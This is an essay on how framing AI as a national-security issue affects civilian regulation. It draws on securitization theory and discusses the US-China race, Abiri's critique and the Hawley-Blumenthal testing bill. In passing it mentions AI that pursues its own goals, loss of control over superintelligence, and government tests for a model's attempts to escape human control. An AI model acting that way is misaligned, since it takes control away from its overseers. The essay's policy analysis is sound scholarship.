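# The securitization of AI and its effect on civilian regulation

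## What securitization means and what counts as civilian restraint

Securitization is the process by which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, and others accept it as one, so that measures outside ordinary politics seem justified. Researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, chiefly Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, developed the concept in the field of international relations in the 1990s. Scholars have since applied it to migration, disease, climate change, terrorism and, recently, artificial intelligence. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) notes that people in the United States increasingly frame AI as a national security issue, and that the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency have taken on a role in overseeing it.

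The effect of securitization on ordinary regulation is disputed. A government that regards AI as a matter of survival might remove rules that slow its development. It might also impose limits that no legislature would otherwise have passed, and it might leave control of those limits to the president and the security agencies. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some terms, most of them from the Copenhagen School of security studies.

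### The Copenhagen School's theory

The concept of securitization grew out of a debate in the 1980s, when many scholars wanted to extend "security" beyond armies and borders to cover poverty, human rights and the environment. Buzan and Wæver agreed that a threat need not be military. But they worried that the word would lose its meaning if it covered everything desirable, and that calling an issue a security matter would bring the habits of military defence into fields where those habits do harm. So they kept the traditional focus on survival and asked how people come to treat an issue as a matter of survival.

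*Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gave securitization theory its standard form. The book, as extracted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), places public issues on a spectrum. Non-politicized issues are those that governments leave alone and few people debate. Politicized issues are part of public policy, so officials make decisions and spend money on them, subject to debate and the usual rules. Securitized issues are at the far end, where leaders claim that the danger is too urgent for those rules. An issue's place on the spectrum depends little on how many people it kills. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet most societies accept road deaths as normal, while governments after September 2001 cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights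 and war.

An issue becomes securitized through a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of an utterance that performs an action, such as saying "I do" at a wedding. The securitizing actor, usually a minister, a government or another member of an elite, declares that something valuable, called the referent object, faces an existential threat. The referent object is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community, the climate or a single species. The actor then claims a right to extraordinary measures, such as force, secrecy or special powers, on the grounds that normal procedure would be too slow.

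All of this is still only a securitizing move. Securitization also requires a relevant audience, either the public or other elites, to accept that the threat is real and that ordinary rules cannot meet it. A president who calls a new AI model a mortal danger but persuades neither audience has made only a securitizing move.

Buzan and his co-authors named some conditions that make an audience more likely to accept a security claim. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) lists and examines them. The speech has to follow the grammar of security by claiming that survival is at stake, that the issue comes before all others, and that action cannot wait. The speaker needs a position of authority with the audience. Features of the alleged threat also matter, because an audience that already associates them with danger needs less persuading.

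### The case for less security

The founders were wary of the process they described. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver objected that governments and their critics both assumed more security is always better. He thought it was often worse. When a state calls a development a security problem, it claims a special right to block it by any means necessary, and its own elites decide how far that right extends. Anyone who wants political change then faces an opponent who can change the rules partway through. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics", and he used the term "desecuritization" for returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political bargaining and law.

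Wæver's main evidence comes from Cold War Europe. The communist governments of Eastern Europe regarded almost any dealings between their citizens and the West as a danger to the system's survival, which gave them a constant pretext for acting against reformers. Western politicians who pursued détente, especially in West Germany, tried to remove that pretext by reassuring those governments about the status quo. The governments then had fewer excuses to invoke security, and some questions of human rights and exchange became matters for negotiation. Wæver attributes the collapse of 1989 to a loss of confidence inside the ruling elites rather than to détente, which he credits with a softening that let another kind of change happen.

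The environment was a harder case, because people who called it a security issue often wanted more done about it. Wæver grants that the word "security" mobilizes people and sets priorities, but he collects several warnings against using it here. Environmental damage is mostly unintended, whereas security practice developed to deal with opponents who intend harm. Security thinking implies a centralized state response, which the political scientist Richard Moss judged ill suited to global problems. It also divides the world into us and them, which draws attention away from one's own share in the harm. Finally, it defends whatever exists now, whether or not it deserves defending. Wæver leans towards Buzan's alternative of treating pollution as an economic matter, in which producers and tax officials count its cost, over an approach that gives the state emergency powers.

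Much of this applies to AI, but not all of it. Nobody would intend an accident with a powerful model, and rivalry with China can distract from what domestic companies are building. However, a hostile state can steal a model and a criminal can misuse one, and security institutions exist to deal with dangers of this kind.

Wæver's preference for desecuritization was never absolute. In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, a long reply to critics who had called the theory racist, Wæver and Buzan (2020) repeat that desecuritization is better in the abstract but that a particular situation may call for the opposite. Securitization always has drawbacks, including a narrower range of choices and more power for a smaller elite, and whether the urgency justifies them depends on the case. Some critics of the school think the climate crisis is already urgent enough to justify them. Wæver and Buzan also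 accept Claudia Aradau's correction that an issue can leave emergency politics and pass to technical experts who manage it as a risk, with no more public argument than before. Moving an AI rule from a security council to a closed committee of engineers, for example, would not make it political again.

### Routine and risk

The Copenhagen account focuses on a dramatic moment in which a leader speaks, an audience agrees and the usual rules no longer apply. Paris School researchers, whose central figure is Didier Bigo, instead study the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) argue that security talk often doesn't mention emergency. It presents a certain order as natural, and people repeat it in everyday politics. Professional habits and technology produce many of the effects that the Copenhagen School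 attributes to speeches.

*'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, gives two examples. Thierry Balzacq found that once officials could use the European Union's information-sharing databases together, the databases helped turn some of those officials into security professionals. Tugba Basaran studied airport waiting zones, which look like an exception to the normal rule of law, and showed that governments often create such apparent exceptions through ordinary legislation. Bigo adds that security professionals tend to extend their field. They have grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together as security issues, and other ways of seeing those issues, such as in terms of inequality, have become less influential.

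Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, calls the two approaches the logic of exception and the logic of routine, and finds each inadequate alone. Researchers who study exceptions miss gradual build-up, while those who study routine have trouble explaining sudden change or distinguishing security practices from ordinary office administration. He sketches two ways of combining the approaches. A declaration may start the process and routine then entrench it, or the practices may come first and a later declaration legitimize them. In AI policy, the second sequence would occur if companies and security agencies made a habit of consulting privately before launches, and a president only later announced that national security demands it.

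A separate revision concerns the language itself. Corry, in *Securitisation and riskification*, argued that much of what scholars had called the securitization of climate change was something else. Threat-based security language is about direct causes of harm. Risk-based language is about the conditions that make harm possible, and it leads to long-term precaution in place of emergency defence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply the distinction to AI, with a scheme they adapt from Rhinard and colleagues that also covers ordinary politics:

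| | Threat-based language | Risk-based language | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct, existential harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | An issue that people can measure, adjust and govern |
| What they propose | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | Trade-offs with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |

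The same worry can take any of these forms. Suppose a model could help someone make a pathogen. One official might name a terrorist group and demand secret powers over the model. Another might require every developer to test for the ability and keep a margin below some limit. A third might weigh the danger against the model's use in medicine and look for a compromise. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour managing risks over identifying adversaries because they expect it to support more durable and cooperative rules. They studied how twenty-five official, expert and press texts discuss AI, which can't show which rules last.

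### Who the audience is, and what counts as extraordinary

The audience is one of the two Copenhagen School terms that critics have criticized most. Stritzel points out that in real cases an observer often cannot tell which audience matters, what follows if there are several, or when one has been persuaded. He also asks what the model of speaker and audience could mean under a dictator. He sees an unresolved choice behind these problems. In some passages the School's founders treat the utterance itself as the complete act, while in others they describe securitization as a social process in which an audience may refuse.

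The other term is "extraordinary". Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, compares conflicting passages from the 1998 book. One makes emergency action and rule-breaking components of securitization, while another requires only that the argument about the threat resonate enough to make an emergency measure legitimate, even if nobody adopts one. On the stricter reading, a government that talks of AI as a mortal danger and then issues a modest reporting rule has failed to securitize it, while on the looser one it may have succeeded before writing the rule.

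Defenders of the theory say that "extraordinary" is relative by design. Wæver and Buzan explain that "normal politics" means whatever passed as normal in a given society until someone invoked a threat to suspend it, not specifically calm liberal debate. The theory leaves the term unspecified so that the concept can work in both democracies and dictatorships. Wæver responds to those who would drop the exception and count routine measures too by asking how anyone could recognize the new forms as security if the distinctive form of securitization is what lets a scholar observe it.

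This is a fair defence of the concept, but the observer must still establish a baseline for each case. Floyd helps with this for liberal democracies, where she says governments seldom suspend the law outright. She counts a measure as exceptional if it requires a new law or new emergency powers that only the threat makes permissible, or if the state uses its existing security apparatus on a kind of issue that the apparatus had not handled before. She counts what officials can do under existing non-emergency law as ordinary. The criterion about existing apparatus suits AI well because governments can apply old export or procurement powers to a technology that the drafters never imagined. Her definition also implies that an act of Congress can be exceptional in content even when the procedure is entirely regular, so content and procedure need separate checks.

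The defenders have conceded more about the audience. Wæver has acknowledged that the term "audience" needs a better definition and probably some differentiation, according to *‘Securitization’ revisited*. The repairs proposed there include looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers the actor. Paul Roe's study of the Iraq war shows why this helps. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win the British public's moral support for an invasion but obtained Parliament's formal support, which was enough. For American AI policy, the enabling audience might be Congress or a court. Where an old statute already gives the president the power, the legislators who passed it consented long ago to a different use of that power.

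Floyd would remove the audience from the definition of successful securitization. She counts a securitization as complete when an actor declares a threat, when that actor or a subordinate changes behaviour in response, and when the actor justifies the change by the threat. People without the power to make or order such a change can only make what she calls securitizing requests. A scientist who warns a Senate committee about human extinction is making a request, and the government that then restricts a model on those grounds securitizes. This definition is more practical for tracing cause and effect, but it leaves out whether anyone outside the executive agreed, and the consent of a legislature is part of what makes a measure civilian.

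### Civilian brakes and two stories about AI

Civilian regulatory restraint, or a civilian brake, is a limit on AI development or release that legislatures, civilian agencies, the American states or the courts set and enforce. The limits that matter most here are those on frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. A company's voluntary promise is not a civilian brake, because the company can withdraw it. A classified order from the White House is not one either, even if it stops a dangerous release. An agency's name is not enough to show whether its limits are civilian brakes. The US Commerce Department, for example, is a civilian department, but it also administers export controls, which are an instrument of national security.

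Controls on AI can restrict a model's development or its release. A development control limits what a company may train or use internally, for example by capping the computing power of a training run or requiring approval before one starts. A release control limits only who may use a finished model and when, for example by requiring a review before launch or barring foreign customers. News reports that a government has "stopped" a model can obscure this difference. Under a release control alone, the company can still run the model on its own servers, use it for research and use it to help build the next one, so development can continue while the public sees a pause. Release controls can still slow development indirectly, because a company that cannot sell a model has less money to train its successor. Whether they do depends on how long the control lasts and how easily the company can raise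 funds elsewhere.

Officials and advocates who speak of AI in security terms also frame it in two different ways. In the asset framing, AI is a capability that the nation must win, and the threat is a rival who gets it first. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the United States must keep its lead over China on the way to superintelligence. In the danger framing, AI is a hazard that the nation, or humanity, must contain. A one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, signed by many leading researchers in 2023, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scholars use the term macrosecuritization when the referent object is humanity as a whole.

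Either framing can be expressed in threat-based or risk-based language. Someone who fears the technology itself may ask for unhurried safety testing or for emergency powers, and someone who fears losing a race may ask for a crash programme or for steady spending on research. A text can also combine both framings. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win partly because he thought superintelligence was dangerous, and he expected a safe lead to leave time for caution. One therefore cannot predict from a speaker's framing what will happen to civilian restraint.

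The actions governments and companies then take are easier to observe. Three tests apply to any measure: who decides, by what procedure, and whether frontier development or release slows.

The deciding body is usually documented. It may be a legislature, a civilian regulator or a judge, or it may be the president, the defence department or an intelligence agency. Where several take part, the deciding body is the one whose refusal is binding. An agency that only advises is not the deciding body, however prominently the announcement names it.

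The documents behind a restraint show what procedure the government followed. Every company can read the limit in a statute or published rule, and a company that objects can go to court. At the other extreme, the government may set a classified threshold, send a letter to a single firm, or make a telephone call that leaves no document. The Paris School's warning also applies here, since an unannounced practice can bind companies as firmly as a law.

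Slowing is the hardest to establish. The signs are a training run that a company postpones or shrinks, a launch that comes later than planned, or a model that goes to fewer customers. Development and release need separate entries because one can stop while the other continues. The timing of a delay is weak evidence on its own, since a company that delays a launch in the week of a government request may have had a fault to fix. The delay is stronger evidence if the company had already announced a date or if it gives the request as its reason.

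## The view that security framing weakens civilian regulation

The asset framing gives a government a direct reason to regulate AI less. In its strongest form the reasoning has five steps:

1. The country that leads in advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage in wealth, weapons and intelligence.
2. A hostile rival is close behind and wants the lead.
3. Safety rules take time. A company that has to test, document and wait for approval finishes later than one that doesn't.
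4. The rival ignores those rules, so it gains whatever time the leader loses.
5. Each month of delay is therefore a loss of security, and a country that adopts such rules alone is disarming while its opponent arms.

Treating the AI race as a matter of national survival shifts the burden of proof onto supporters of regulation. In ordinary politics, a legislator can defend a testing requirement by comparing its cost with the harm it might prevent, and settle for a compromise. If national survival is at stake, the rule's supporters have to show that it will cause no significant delay, or that the danger at home is greater than the danger of defeat. Both are hard to show about an accident that hasn't happened yet. President Trump expressed the premise of this argument in the statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum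 and Dung, 2026) quotes as an example of the race narrative.

Critics of this reasoning claim that security framing causes governments to drop civilian rules, and that dropping those rules makes the country less safe. People often treat these as one claim, but either could be true without the other. A government might deregulate out of fear of China and be right to do so, or it might deregulate to please companies and make the country less safe.

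### The race argument in official and company texts

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every mental task. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission reasoned that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power. It recommended that Congress give the executive branch money and multiyear contracting authority for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", which gives orders top priority in the defence supply system.

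Neither measure repeals a safety rule or sets a safety condition on the programme. The commission's list of recommendations also includes prior approval for Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies, so it was not against regulation in general. Axios (2025) noted that the Trump administration and Congress already intended to regulate the AI industry lightly when the proposal arrived.

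The companies tied the rivalry to domestic rules more explicitly. In March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It counted American state laws among China's advantages, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Under OpenAI's proposal, voluntary cooperation with the federal government would replace civilian regulation by the states. Companies would share knowledge and access in return for relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security.

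In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. But it objected to a national security measure on similar grounds, warning that the Biden administration's AI export rules put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers and could undermine competitiveness. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the companies disagreed on other points.

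In Floyd's terms, the commission and the companies could only make securitizing requests, whereas Vice President JD Vance spoke for a government. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but "by building" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and said he wanted a "deregulatory flavor" (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). The United States did not join a summit statement that more than 60 nations signed (Associated Press, 2025).

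The speech is weaker evidence of security framing than it first appears. In that passage, Vance argued for light regulation to keep an industry healthy. In the extract that Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* transcribes, he mentioned hostile foreign adversaries when promising that the government would safeguard American AI, which is a reason for control. He also said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", and Hodges (2025) noted this caveat with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* also praised him, for choosing "permissionless innovation" over European precaution. Someone could hold that free-market position even if China had no AI industry.

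### Abiri's case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

The most detailed criticism of the race argument is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University. Abiri calls the belief that states must give up safety oversight to win the race "Regulation Sacrifice." He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it, leaving aside whether "race" is the right metaphor. He thinks deregulation serves security only if three premises are all true: a lead will last, rules slow development enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than loosely governed AI takes away.

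Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead in AI. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and drew $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

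Abiri's explanation is that AI spreads like other software. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold in about two years, developers released most new foundation models openly, and researchers carried their knowledge between employers. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 after spending about $6 million on training, using chips that American export rules had restricted. Abiri grants that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher.

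Those figures are now out of date. In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail them by some months. The gap is still short, though someone extending the 2025 trend might have expected it to close for good. Test scores can also exaggerate convergence, because any gap has to shrink once the leading models approach the maximum score.

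Abiri calls the premise about delay the "low drag assumption", a confusing name for the assumption that drag is high. His evidence against it comes mostly from other industries. The "sandbox" run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, in which firms test new products under supervision, cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees from drug companies and fixed timetables. IBM reported that data-provenance standards cut the time it needed to clear third-party data by 58%. Abiri also credits California's zero-emission rules with giving rise to Tesla.

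Most of this evidence compares good regulation with worse regulation. The sandbox firms moved faster than firms under ordinary authorisation, but that doesn't show how fast they would have moved without a regulator. The same is true of the drug companies. IBM was describing its own governance programme. Environmental rules may well push an industry towards better technology over many years, but that won't reassure an official worried about the next six months. Abiri concedes that bad rules are expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

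One of Abiri's examples counts against him. To show that China regulates too, he mentions that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months. A delay that long matters when the whole lead is a matter of months. Abiri could have answered that the assessment delayed only the release and left Baidu free to keep training. His argument is weaker because he doesn't separate release controls from development controls.

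Abiri assesses the net effect on security using a timetable that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the Senate in 2023. The near-term threats are disinformation and cyberattacks. A fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices in May 2023, and Abiri thinks labelling, disclosure and liability rules are the main defences against such incidents. He worries that within one to three years models will help more people make biological weapons, and that nobody will reliably test models or screen orders for synthetic DNA unless the law requires it. The longer-term threat is AGI that pursues its own goals and that nobody can recall after deployment.

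This is the most persuasive part of the article because it answers the asset framing in terms of security. An accident or a pathogen is a security failure no matter who was ahead at the time. However, Abiri writes much more about what a country loses by deregulating than about what it might lose by coming second.

### The reply from those who favour speed

People who favour faster AI development often argue from its dangers too. If powerful AI is hazardous, they say, it would be more hazardous under a less scrupulous government, and an American pause would not stop that government from building it. Amodei told the Senate that a pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Sarah Kreps, in an essay for Perry World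 House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that developing AGI faster could make the strategic balance more stable.

Opponents of AI regulation also argue that rules restrain only those who follow them. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said President Biden's executive order had "hamstrung" American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same. Abiri answers that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including filings and security assessments. Chinese companies are therefore regulated too, but the rules cover products for the public and don't prevent a laboratory or a ministry from training a stronger model for its own use. This makes Sacks's objection weak against American controls on releasing models but fairly strong against controls on developing them.

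Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Such a year is conceivable if AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one faster, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months could then become a very large difference in capability.

Under that assumption, Abiri's evidence that the gap is narrowing loses its force, because a leader with a one-year advantage could disable its rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival caught up. The importance of his evidence about delay then depends on the size of the lead. A two-month review would reduce an eight-month American lead to six months, which may still be enough, but it would eliminate a one-month lead. Advocates of speed seldom say how large a lead they are assuming.

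Two of his arguments still hold. The first is that a rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, catches up at once, so a leader that neglects security has no lead to use. The second is that a government gains nothing by being first to build a superintelligent system it cannot control. Rendall and colleagues regard losing control as the new danger in an AI race, alongside the familiar ones of being overtaken and of starting a war. This danger grows as the lead shrinks, because a government in a hurry has to rely on a system it has hardly tested.

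Analysts disagree about whether a short lead could be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite some who fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, and others, including the political scientist James Fearon, who expect countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that believing in a decisive lead is dangerous in itself, because a state that expects to lose its deterrent may strike early in a crisis. Anyone who argues for deregulation on the grounds that a lead would be decisive therefore has to accept that the rival can anticipate it too.

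*The Selfish Moratorium*, by contrast, questions whether racing is rational. It introduces a game-theoretic paper by Roussel and colleagues (2026), who argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Whether the story creates the race

The race argument assumes that the rival is determined to race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks American talk of a race helps to create one. In The Wire China, he argues that China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) but American companies are. Transformer, drawing on a paper he co-wrote, reports that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading applications through industry. Nor has the Chinese government made a concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would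 need. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

He also warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which American leaders announce a race and act on it, Chinese officials conclude that they are in one, and their response confirms what the Americans said. Transformer reports one piece of direct evidence for this. In the summer of 2025, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai told the researcher Samm Sacks that the opening line of the US AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

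A single remark can't show that Chinese policy changed, and some of the rivalry is older than the American story of a race. In a 2017 plan, China set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and alarm in Washington followed. Abiri notes that in 2018 Xi Jinping was telling officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. None of this amounts to a race for AGI, since a government can compete hard over chips and industry without believing that the first to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "dangerous fiction" fits the story of a race for that advantage, but it would be an exaggeration if applied to the competition as a whole.

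### Whether security framing causes deregulation

Even if Abiri were entirely right about security, he would not have shown why governments deregulate. There is good evidence that opponents of regulation invoke the AI race with China. Transformer describes the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the race in 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that help China towards AI superiority.

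The use of a security argument against regulation does not show that the argument affected the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without regard to how risky their uses were. Officials also don't always believe security claims. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money, and one of them later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Samm Sacks, however, says it is an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

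The revocation of Biden's order is a better test, because it removed actual federal safeguards. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. A week later, David Sacks defended the decision by pointing to R1, a new model that DeepSeek had released only on the day of the revocation. His remark is evidence of how the administration justified the decision afterwards, but not of what caused it. The order that followed on 23 January named national security as one aim of American dominance in AI, along with human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

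Security framing alone is harder to reconcile with the difference between Biden's and Trump's policies. Biden's officials were at least as preoccupied with China as Trump's. Transformer quotes Axios reporters as saying that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China. Yet Biden's administration combined the framing of AI as a race with China with safety requirements at home and strict controls on chip exports, while Trump's kept the framing and dropped the safety requirements. Because the same framing accompanied both policies, it cannot be a sufficient cause of either. The administrations also differed in their views on markets, their ties to particular investors and how seriously they took the prospect of AGI, all of which bear on regulation.

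The evidence better supports a weaker causal claim, that the race story gives people who want fewer rules for commercial or ideological reasons a public argument that is hard to oppose, and makes the rules harder for others to defend. Establishing a stronger claim would require finding decision-makers who supported a rule and then abandoned it because of China. Even the weaker effect has limits. Congress did not enact a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, although the moratorium's supporters warned of losing to China. The export controls of June 2026, in which the government cited security to restrict American frontier models, are an apparent counterexample.

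## The view that security framing produces restraint

If attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done in Washington, as Samm Sacks says, people who want limits on AI can use security arguments too. Some of them think they have little choice, because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after less than fifteen months, and Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by the end of 2025. A legislator who won't vote for a testing rule to protect consumers might vote for the same rule to stop a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen.

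According to *When is securitization morally required*, a chapter on Floyd's theory of just securitization, a government may securitize an issue if that looks like the best option, but is obliged to do so only after plausible and less harmful alternatives have failed. AI policy doesn't clearly meet the condition for obligation, because California and New York have passed laws on frontier models by ordinary means. The case that security framing can add something to ordinary regulation is stronger than the case that it is required.

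### What security institutions can provide

A new civilian regulator has to find money, staff and legal authority, while security agencies already have all three. They also have knowledge that nobody else is allowed to hold. A tester checking whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon has to know which of its answers are correct, and the correct answers are classified. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads, on software to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. A consumer protection agency would not have had the expertise to do this.

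Existing legal powers matter even more when Congress is not passing new ones. Biden's order required companies to report any training run that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on military supplies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that such reporting duties fit easily within normal politics, since drug and aviation companies have similar ones. They expect that only securitization could lead to a stricter system, in which the government registers, monitors and controls every model above some level of capability.

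The content of Biden's rule was ordinary, but he still needed a security statute to impose it. A rule that a president imposes alone under an old statute is vulnerable because the next president can undo it without anyone else's agreement, as happened in January 2025.

### Positive linkage and biological weapons

Security policy is usually national, but many AI dangers cross borders. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells respond with the idea of positive linkage, which they take from Buzan and Wæver. When several states face the same threat, one that protects itself can protect the others without meaning to. For example, a government that decides AI-assisted biological weapons endanger its own population might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders. That would also make other countries safer from an epidemic.

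Linkage can work even when the motive is rivalry. If the United States makes its AI companies protect their model weights from China, the weights will also be harder for criminals and terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments may also come to share an interest in keeping AI from giving private groups the means of large-scale violence. They see national action as the easier first step because a state can use its own agencies before persuading anyone abroad.

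Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the American renunciation of biological weapons as their historical example. President Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, opened for signature in 1972. They attribute the American decision to a national interest in keeping the weapons from spreading to adversaries, and argue that it nonetheless lowered the risk of biological attack for everyone.

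The sequence was less simple than this suggests, since Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The United States also gave up very little. It had a nuclear arsenal, and biological weapons were slow, unpredictable and cheap enough for much weaker states to copy. An official who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world would expect to give up far more through restraint.

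The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory and killed 68 people. The precedent is good evidence that security reasoning can lead one country to end a dangerous programme, but not that a rival will do the same.

AI has a similar problem with models made elsewhere. A safeguard on American models protects other countries only until someone releases an equally capable model without it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are only some months behind, so a safeguard that only American companies adopted would protect the rest of the world for about that long.

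### Incident reporting and mandatory testing

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that companies be legally required to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model to the public. The case is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each step. For example, a company might claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, and support this partly by claiming that the model cannot help a technically skilled user with no security training to find and exploit software flaws.

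Ortega then defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the case. If a researcher shows that such a user can exploit flaws with the model's help, the company has an incident to report, even though nobody has attacked anything. The company must tell a government agency immediately, within 24 hours at most. The agency can coordinate an emergency response and examine the model to find the cause. It can also order every relevant company, not just the one that reported, to improve its security and safety procedures.

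This is a clever way to catch near misses, but it depends on how the company writes the case, because a vague claim is hard to weaken. The agency's main powers also begin only after an incident. The regime covers models in public use, although Ortega notes that companies could write similar cases for models they use internally.

Ortega justifies each part by comparing it with rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where the worst accidents could quickly kill thousands of people. These comparisons only partly support the case for security framing. American controls on dangerous pathogens did grow after the anthrax letters of 2001. But aviation regulators investigate crashes and rewrite rules mainly to protect passengers, so ordinary safety politics can also produce a strict system for handling incidents.

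The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. Senate that September, would create stronger obligations. Its main provisions are:

- The Energy Department would set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part.
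- On request, they would hand over code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the model.
- Nobody could release a model without meeting these duties. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day.
- The department would run classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to defeat a model's safeguards, and look for signs that it might escape human control.
- Within 360 days, the department would recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

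The bill bars the release of a model if its developer refuses the tests, but a company that took part and supplied what the department asked for could lawfully release even a model that performed alarmingly. The immediate effect on release would be a delay for testing, and any licensing system would need another act of Congress. The duty to participate also applies before release, because the bill defines developers to include anyone who has taken steps to begin a training run, but the bill contains no power to stop that run.

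The bill would still be a civilian restraint, judged by who decides and by what procedure. Congress would set the duty in a public statute, although the testing itself would be secret. The bill lists national security first among its concerns, but also names public safety, civil liberties and jobs. Hawley had attacked technology companies for years on grounds unrelated to defence, so his sponsorship is weak evidence that security arguments persuade people who distrust regulation to support it.

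### Restraint through deterrence or a national lead

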